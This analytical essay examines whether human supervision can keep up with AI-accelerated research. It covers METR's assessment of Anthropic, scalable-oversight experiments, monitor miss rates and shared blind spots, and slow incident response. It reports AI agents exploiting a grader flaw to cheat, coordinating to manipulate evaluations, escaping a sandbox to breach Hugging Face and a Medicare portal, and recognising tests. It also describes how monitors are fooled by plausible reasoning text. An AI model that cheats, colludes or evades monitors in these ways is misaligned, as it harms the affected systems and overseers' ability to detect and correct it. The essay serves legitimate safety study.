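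Asking the staff is no more reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a METR trial that Kwa describes, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do, and the tools were older. But when METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

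Tests on a fixed task avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic gives each new model the same kind of job, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its model averaged a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 a newer one achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The gain is very large, but it covers only one step of research, and people had already chosen the goal and how to score it.

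Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion over the researcher's choice 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from the best model of April 2026. The increase is evidence that newer models are improving, but the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the sample contains only moments when the researcher's choice could have been better.

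In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to measure directly how its AI research and development was divided between Claude and people. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

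The index rose sharply, from 1% to 26% in six months, though a model that misjudges its own role could distort this result. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude took over a task but finished it no sooner than a person would have, the index would rise without the research going any faster. That might be worse for supervision than faster research, since fewer people would know the work first-hand and nobody would have gained any time.

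### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as before. It is the best outside evidence on the pace of research at any AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They also examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

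METR's estimate compares the recent pace of improvement with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and covers only well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

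In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capability jumped once and the pace of improvement otherwise stayed the same. An outside supervisor without access to the company's unreleased models could therefore have defensibly concluded that progress had not sped up.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. Other explanations remain possible, such as an unusually slow period before October 2025, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the initial rise.

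If the 80% is roughly right, improvements at Anthropic do feed back into research, so χ and a are both well above zero. This doesn't show that R exceeds 1. A laboratory that worked at twice its old pace all year would have the same average as one that rose steadily from its old pace to three times that pace. Only the second would still be accelerating at the end of the year, and that might be because it had hired many more researchers.

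The figures that would help most are not public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are relevant to σ and χ. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but outsiders must rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

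Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same report. Cotra argues that progress comes partly from the growth of training runs, which has not sped up, so better methods must be arriving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Since faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that labour has sped up about ten times, with great uncertainty.

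Under Kwa's formula, a speed-up of only 3.5 times is enough for a doubling. Cotra's figure is almost three times as large because she separates better methods from larger training runs and allows for ideas getting harder to find (Burtsev's σ). Making this allowance seems right, but nobody has published a measurement of how large it should be at Anthropic. Cotra's figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, although earlier self-reports were unreliable.

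The timing of these reports is a small example of slow supervision. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared 16 weeks after 15 July, the date it assessed. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models at that date were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

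## Whether AI assistance lets supervision keep pace

The fourth premise is that people will fall behind even when AI helps them supervise. There is good reason to question this, because whatever makes AI better at research may also make it better at checking research. The online shop cannot pay clerks to read 5,000 refund decisions a day, but it could have a second AI model read them all and pass the doubtful ones to a clerk.

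Researchers call this approach scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker system could be a person, an older model, or both together. The arguments that this will work are that checking work is often easier than producing it, that AI monitors run at machine speed, and that they improve along with the models they watch.

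### When checking is easier than producing

Someone may have to try 23 primes to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but can check a proposed answer of 83 and 97 with one multiplication.

Computer-checked proofs have the same advantage on a much larger scale. A mathematician or an AI model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The part of the program that has to be right is small enough for specialists to examine, and it works the same way on ten lines as on a million. Checking takes no mathematical talent, so the program rejects an invalid step no matter how clever the author is.

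People still have to read the theorem, because the program confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. Suppose the shop's engineers obtain a proof that no refund can exceed the purchase price. The proof may be thousands of lines long, but the engineers need to read only the claim and the definitions it uses. If one definition includes delivery charges in the price and the shop meant to leave them out, the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. The engineers can find that mistake by reading a page. The proof also doesn't show whether a given customer was owed anything.

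Very little research can be specified this precisely. Suppose an AI agent compares two ways of training a model and recommends the second. A checker can confirm that the code ran and the arithmetic is right. To know whether the recommendation is sound, it would also have to judge whether the comparison was fair, whether the test measured anything important, and whether a third method would have done better. The agent never tried a third method, so the checker has no record of one to examine.

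Repeating a comparison exactly takes as much computing as running it the first time, so a supervisor with a tenth of the agent's computing resources could repeat only one comparison in ten. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, similarly argues that an assistant that completes a few well-defined tasks is fairly easy to evaluate, while an autonomous research organisation is much harder.

Most work falls somewhere in between. *Confirmation bias* reports that people and models working together have answered questions better than either did alone, but other researchers found that the benefit of such teams depends heavily on the task. The fourth premise is therefore weak for work that resembles a proof and much stronger for work that resembles research. Supervisors can influence the mix somewhat by refusing work that doesn't come in a form they can easily check. The shop could reject any new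 refund rule that comes without a proof that it respects the price limit, but a laboratory would find it harder to demand a proof that its agents are studying the right question.

### What happens to the flags

The claim about speed is the easiest to accept. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a session, and found four such tests. A person spending one minute on each transcript would need about eight million hours, or some 4,500 working years.

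Monitors can also watch an agent while it is running, to try to stop it before it does harm. Companies typically use one advanced AI agent to read another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models.

But a fast monitor often hands work to a person, who is slower. The institute's directors wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. He read part of their letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), to a parliamentary committee the next day, as the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) records.

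ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, gives its figures on review. About 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

That proportion doesn't prove that supervision failed, because most flags are false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose agents produce ten million transcripts, of which one in 10,000 contains a real violation. A monitor that catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts will raise about 100,800 flags, and only 800 of them will be real. Reading every flagged transcript at ten minutes each would take one person more than nine years.

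What people learn from reading 50 flags depends on how they choose them. In this example, 50 flags drawn at random would contain 0.4 real violations on average, so the readers would probably find none. If another model ranked the flags by seriousness and people read the top 50, they might see the worst cases, but they would depend on that model's ranking for the other 99,950 or so. AI assistance finds the suspicious transcripts in this case, but supervision is now limited by how far people can trust the models that pick out the ones that matter.

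### Weaker overseers against stronger models

If people are to rely on monitors' judgement, it matters whether that judgement improves as fast as the systems being supervised. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models of different abilities play against each other, with a "Guard" trying to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" trying to defeat it.

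They used Elo ratings, which come from chess, and gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. A Guard rated G has a 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)) chance of beating a Houdini rated H. That chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the Houdini leads by 400 points. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

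They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, rise in a straight line with general ability, and then flatten again once there is nothing left to learn. A simple counting game followed that pattern. They then fitted lines to four games that more closely resemble supervision.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gained from greater general ability | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
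|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy through discussion and votes | Both, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after two models argue | Mainly Guards | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot hidden harmful behaviour in a short program | Both, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Mainly Guards | 9.4% |

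The last column gives estimates for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The gap is the difference in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues found that this chance fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

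The formula also shows how much intermediate models can help. Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both players are equally able, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game.

| Gap in general ability | Success in one step | Success with the best chain | Steps in that chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 2 |
| 800 | 9% | 33% | 4 |
| 1,200 | 1% | 19% | 6 |

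Smaller steps make each check easier, but each extra step is another chance to fail. Even the best chain succeeds less often as the gap grows, and without the Guard's head start, a chain doesn't help. For example, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only about 6% of the time.

The experiments support the claim that monitors improve with the models, since more capable models were generally better Guards. But monitors can improve and still be inadequate. In Wargames, the Guards improved while the Houdinis barely did, yet that game had the lowest success rate. The success rate in Debate was much higher, near 50%, but a judge choosing at random would also pick the right side of a single debate half the time. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US requirement that aircraft have a fatality rate below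 one in 100,000 per hour. The units differ, but no regulator would accept supervision that succeeds only about half the time.

These percentages should not be applied to current systems, because the players included older models such as GPT-4o, and Engels and colleagues had instructed them to act as adversaries. The hidden code was often obvious to people, and stronger Houdinis were no better at concealing it, only more likely to write code that worked. The debate game also assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to mislead the judge. That worry is now less hypothetical because, by ai-monitor's account of the letter, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated in July 2026 to manipulate their own evaluation, even though they were supposed to be isolated.

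The letter also reports that a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, missed 19% of the known violations when it monitored another model. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

Surprisingly, the monitor did much worse when it had more to read, likely because the reasoning text contains an innocent explanation for the action and the monitor accepts it. This result is awkward for companies that rely on monitors reading reasoning text. Both figures also cover only violations that people already knew about, and nobody can calculate a miss rate for unknown violations.

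A monitor that misses 19% of violations may be tolerable if harm takes several steps. An agent that needs three separate violations to do damage has a 0.7% chance of getting all three past the monitor (0.19 × 0.19 × 0.19), if the misses are independent. But if the monitor misses the first because it misinterprets what the agent is doing, it may well miss the other two for the same reason.

Meanwhile, the AI Security Institute found in pre-release tests that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to ai-monitor, newer models increasingly solve complex tasks without visible intermediate steps. GPT-6.2 Astra also identified that it was being tested in 85% of the institute's test runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. Good behaviour in those runs is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though recognising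 a test doesn't mean that the model behaved differently because of it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that present safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

### A race between monitoring and evasion

Whether supervision keeps pace depends on more than how accurate monitors are today, because AI will help build both the next monitors and the systems they will monitor. In 2026 EleutherAI published a mathematical model of this race. The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce successors that misbehave in the same way.

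The central term is coverage, m/(m + e), where m is the stock of monitors, audits, filters and corrections for known kinds of misbehaviour, and e is the stock of ways misbehaviour can escape notice. Uncooperative AI adds to e deliberately. Ordinary growth also adds to e, because larger and more automated systems can fail in new ways that nobody yet looks for.

If m and e are both 50, coverage is 50%. If m then grows to 75 while e doubles to 100, coverage falls to 43%, even though the supervisors have 50% more machinery. A company that reports more monitoring each year may therefore be watching a smaller share of what goes wrong.

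The model splits m into problems people have found and problems they have found and fixed. Only the fixed problems hold back uncooperative work. In the model, some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative successors, which EleutherAI calls leakage, but uncooperative work never produces cooperative ones.

As a simplified example, suppose AI does 100 units of work on its successors, of which 5 are uncooperative, and 6% of the cooperative work leaks. Without fixes, the next generation would have 10.7 uncooperative units, 5 carried over and 5.7 from leakage. If fixes remove half of the uncooperative units in each generation, about 5.4 remain after the first, and the number eventually settles just below 6. If fixes remove only a quarter, it settles at about 15, and if they remove a sixth, at about 23.

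The full model lets coverage change over time and includes human labour. With EleutherAI's central estimates, uncooperative work starts at 5% of AI labour and settles near 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In the central case, the share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much as people do to AI development, if automation keeps doubling 2.4 times a year. When EleutherAI repeatedly sampled the uncertain estimates at random, 35% of the runs ended well.

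The outcome depends heavily on a few numbers. In the table, each change leaves the rest of the central estimate alone.

| Change | Where uncooperative work settles |
|---|---|
| Half as much leakage from AI work | About 10% or less |
| Uncooperative AI reproduces itself about 30% less effectively than cooperative AI | About 10% or less |
| About three times as much monitoring | Below 10% |
| About six times the rate of fixing known problems | Below 10%, but never much below 8% |
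| A lower starting share, or human staff who make fewer mistakes | Still about 25% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | About 1.5% |

Developers can choose to do more monitoring or fixing, while the first two rows depend more on what AI turns out to be like. Fixing is limited to the problems that monitoring has found. Better human staff make no lasting difference because human labour becomes a tiny part of the total, leaving the quality of supervision almost entirely dependent on AI. EleutherAI concludes that, if the model is right, the industry invests far too little in safety.

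The last row of the table is the best reason to doubt the headline result. The central estimate treats all observed misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, which EleutherAI acknowledges is not true today. It expects the share that does to grow but has not measured how fast. The estimates of leakage, coverage and the advantage of evasion over monitoring rest on weak evidence, and the model holds several of them constant. The model also assumes that corrections never damage cooperative work by mistake, and that companies would not spend more on safety as they saw misbehaviour rise. Some errors make the forecast too gloomy, but others could make it too optimistic. For example, if a few kinds of misbehaviour reproduce much better than the rest, they could spread faster than an average would suggest.

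The 25% is best read as an example of what plausible numbers can lead to. The idea that coverage is a ratio is more reliable, and it affects how supervisors should read their own statistics. If 5% of work is uncooperative and coverage is 50%, they observe misbehaviour in 2.5% of all work. If the uncooperative share doubles and coverage halves, they still observe 2.5%.

In EleutherAI's runs, the two changes seldom cancelled out so exactly. Observed misbehaviour was a useful warning, so a rising rate is a good reason to act. Of the runs where the observed rate was no higher than today's when AI and people contributed equally, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the runs where it was higher. But every run that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly, and the observed rates of the two stayed within two percentage points of each other indefinitely, so a low rate does not prove that a system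 is safe.

Companies could learn more about what their audits miss by keeping old models and running new audits on them. If each new audit finds more misbehaviour in the same model, the original audit missed more than people thought. EleutherAI found this pattern in documents that Anthropic publishes about its models. Once new audits stop finding anything more, supervisors can estimate how much the original one missed, but by then the company has probably replaced the model.

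### When developers assume that oversight works

A developer could avoid some of these difficulties by showing that its model lacks the ability to get past supervision. Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro by publishing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims.

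DeepMind argued partly by analogy with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be as good at concealment as the best humans to succeed. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not that good.

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on this safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that "oversight is assumed, not evidenced". The safety case's analogy between AI agents and employees holds only if ordinary oversight reliably prevents severe harm by insiders, companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as employees, and the two are alike in the ways that matter. The reviewers found that DeepMind had established none of these conditions.

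They counter the first with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had to conceal anything, because the update had privileged access and the ordinary controls failed. On the other two, DeepMind itself had conceded that companies may watch AI agents less closely than they watch employees, and that the agents may act faster and have more chances to do harm.

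The reviewers wanted operational evidence instead, such as how well people and automated monitors perform under realistic conditions against a system trying to deceive them. They suggested measuring the effects of fatigue, approval delays and lack of context. The letter's 19% and 51% are figures of roughly this kind for one automated monitor. Comparable figures for the people who read its flags would be just as useful.

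The reviewers identified missing evidence but did not find that DeepMind's oversight had failed. They had set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they were unsure whether DeepMind had ever used the safety case to decide on a release. They also praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its weaknesses and considered its gaps typical of the field.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

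One of the reviewers' complaints was that a company may have several monitors and still suffer a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats them all. The monitors should count as separate layers of protection only if there is evidence that they fail independently.

Suppose the shop has two monitors that each miss 19% of the refund agent's violations. If their misses are independent, only 3.6% of violations get past both. But suppose a tenth of all violations fall in a blind spot that the monitors share, and each monitor independently misses a tenth of the rest. Each still misses 19% (10% plus a tenth of 90%), so their individual records look the same. Yet 10.9% of violations now get past both, about three times as many as when the misses were independent. A third monitor of the same kind would lower this to 10.1%, and adding more could not bring it below 10%.

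An AI monitor can be less effective when it resembles the agent it watches, because the agent's mistakes are then concentrated where the monitor is least able to detect them. Suppose both learned from the same records, in which receipts from one airline were always genuine. The agent pays every claim with a receipt from that airline, including forged ones, and the monitor doesn't flag them.

An ordinary test of the monitor would not reveal this. Suppose the monitor misses 2% of the faults planted by testers but 60% of the errors that come from the shared mistake. If 80% of the agent's real errors come from that mistake, the monitor misses about 48% of them overall. The shop can learn little from a low miss rate on planted faults unless those faults resemble the agent's real errors.

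More capable monitors don't automatically solve this, since a company's best monitor is often a copy or close relative of the model it needs to watch. A less capable monitor with different weaknesses can be the better addition. If the shop's second monitor missed 40% of violations independently of the first, the pair would miss 7.6%, compared with 10.9% for the two better monitors that share a blind spot. But experiments by Engels and colleagues suggest that a monitor too far behind the model it watches will miss nearly everything.

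The most dependable checks may be those that differ in kind from the model being checked. A proof checker shares almost nothing with the model that wrote the proof. A payment limit in the shop's software does not depend on anyone's reading of a receipt. Network records show where data went even if the agent's account of its actions is wrong. Each catches only a narrow range of faults, but is unaffected by mistakes in a language model's training.

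Supervisors can test whether the monitors fail independently by giving both the same planted violations and counting how many both miss. With 200 violations and two monitors that each miss 38, they should expect about seven shared misses if the failures are independent, and about 22 with the shared blind spot described above. This test takes little effort, but it covers only the kinds of violation that someone thought to plant. If the testers used a similar model to invent the violations, they may have left out the same cases that the monitors cannot detect.

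The people who check the monitors can also share blind spots, especially if they work for the company that built them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Several organisations are more likely than one to ask different questions, but this will help little if they all rely on the same model to read the transcripts.

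## Correcting or stopping a system in time

Even when reviewers have fallen behind, people can still prevent most of the harm from a fault if they notice it early and stop the system quickly. The fifth premise is that the harm happens before they can do so. Whether that is true depends on how fast a fault does damage and how long people take to respond. Figures for both are available from several well-documented failures in finance and AI.

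### What a delay costs

When a fault does harm at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the damage:

damage ≈ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to run down)

The four times add up to the response time. Run-down is how long the effects continue after someone uses the switch, like the time a car takes to stop after the driver brakes.

Suppose an online shop's refund agent starts paying 100 false claims an hour at noon. A clerk notices at three, and the manager decides at four to shut the agent off. An engineer needs 15 minutes to do it, and the bank goes on paying approved claims for another 45. The response takes five hours in total, and the shop pays 500 false claims. An instant off switch would prevent 25 of those payments, while an hourly check that caught the fault by one o'clock would prevent 200. The shop should therefore work on noticing faults sooner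 before it spends money on a better switch.

The formula doesn't hold when harm is irreversible and happens all at once. If the agent deletes the only copy of the shop's customer records, responding after five minutes saves no more than responding after five hours, so only a control that acts before the deletion would help.

When harm spreads by itself, doubling the response time more than doubles the damage. Suppose one faulty agent passes its fault to others, and the number of faulty agents doubles every ten minutes. There are 64 after an hour and 4,096 after two. If each does harm at the same rate, responding after one hour instead of two prevents more than 98% of the damage, compared with half if the total rate of harm were steady. Switching off the first agent would not end the harm, because the others would continue causing it.

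### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, an incomplete software update cost Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, more than $460 million. The source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function, unused since 2003, was still on its eight servers. It was meant to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician copied the code for a new feature to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the feature went live, the signal that activated it on seven servers activated the old function on the eighth, which kept sending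 orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

Knight could have detected the fault before it did any harm. An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails naming the error between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

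Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up soon after the market opened, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and what to do. Because it had no procedure for such an incident and no clear rule about when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This was a reasonable guess, since the trouble had started the day the feature went live, but it made matters worse because new orders then activated the old function on those servers too.

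Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. A rule to disconnect the system after five minutes without an explanation might have limited the loss to about $50 million. That figure is rough because the loss came from the positions Knight was left with, about $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold, which did not necessarily build up evenly.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected. Assuming the positions grew at an even pace, they would have passed that limit in about a second. But the limit was not connected to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display it, so whoever was watching had to know the figure already. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. One trading group elsewhere in the firm used strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

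Knight is a clear case of harm growing faster than people could correct it, but the SEC concluded that a simple second check of the update, or a procedure for monitoring the e-mails, could have prevented the harm.

### A five-second pause

An automatic stop can work within seconds because people have made the decision beforehand. A well-known example comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC) *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes the September 2010 findings of a joint investigation by CFTC and SEC staff.

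On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a large trader's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As other firms' computers bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, volume rose, and the program sold faster. By 2:45 p.m. the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic rule at the exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

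CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this ultimately led to the rally. CME had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. But the timing fits, and the joint findings also describe selling pressure easing and buyers returning during those five seconds. The pause did not remove the original cause, since the program kept selling for several minutes while prices rose. Nor did it stop many individual shares from falling further, some to a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

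A five-second pause would not have saved Knight, because its router would have resumed sending the same wrong orders. The futures market recovered after its pause because other traders had time to think and step in. With a trip point, a preset value at which a system slows or stops by itself, the system does not have to wait for people to decide, but someone still has to repair the fault before it restarts.

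### The operator who seldom has to act

Companies often plan for a person to watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people do this badly. Its examples came mainly from industrial plants, where a computer ran the process and an operator dealt with whatever the designers could not automate.

The operator's attention is the first thing to fail. Studies of vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

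Operators also lose skills when they stop practising, including the ability to bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. They lose their sense of the plant's current state too. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time, and probably faces a more unusual problem than any the manual operators met in a normal week. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training, since they give operators the least practice.

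A shop clerk who has read 50 correct decisions from the agent every day for a year will probably read the next 50 less carefully, and a manager who has never shut the agent off will take longer to decide whether to do so.

Stopping a system takes little skill where stopping is safe, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. But an aircraft in flight has to stay in the air, so someone must take control of it. Knowing when to press a stop button also takes judgement, as Knight's staff found. Simulators can help people practise, but only for faults that someone has anticipated.

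Bainbridge also limited manual shutdown according to how quickly a process can fail. People can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the process.

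Bainbridge's paper is more than 40 years old, but *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found the same problems in later systems, even though technology had become faster and more reliable. That review relied on published cases, so it could not determine how common the problems were. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly. This problem is worse with AI agents because their behavior, unlike that of the computers she described, is not fully set by written rules.

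### A shortcut that spread in 27 minutes

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes a fault that spread before any person read the complaints about it. As Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472*, the researchers gave 100 AI agents 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. The agents could post on a shared board, message each other, read a library of every accepted solution, and report problems through a private feedback channel.

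After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader that let it accept false proofs. The library made these proofs available to all the agents, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved.

Of 100 DeepMind agents told not to cheat, 14% cheated anyway, including 5% that had hesitated at first. Another 62% never found out about the flaw. The other 24% objected, for example by warning their peers, refusing to continue or reporting the flaw. They could not remove a false proof or dispute a claim, and nobody was monitoring the feedback channel. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers read the complaints afterwards.

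The information was available within minutes, but the formula's time to detect ran until a person opened the reports. Even reading them live might have been too slow. If someone had needed ten minutes to see the first complaint and 20 to confirm it, all the problems would already have been gone. An automatic rule could have frozen the library after the first credible report, although agents might then have used false reports to block their rivals.

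The harm was trivial, since the researchers could discard the false proofs. The rules of the exercise also encouraged agents to rush, because each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted solution. Still, The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs.

### How long the incidents of 2026 went on

Outside simulations, people have taken far longer to respond. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved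 murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but Fortune reported in October that the police objected to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

Much more is documented about the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents' ability to find security flaws when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents had been communicating through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

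| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage and rebuilds the affected service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
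| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents, tells Hugging Face and makes its role public |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with much of the detection and analysis. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that its own agents were the attackers.

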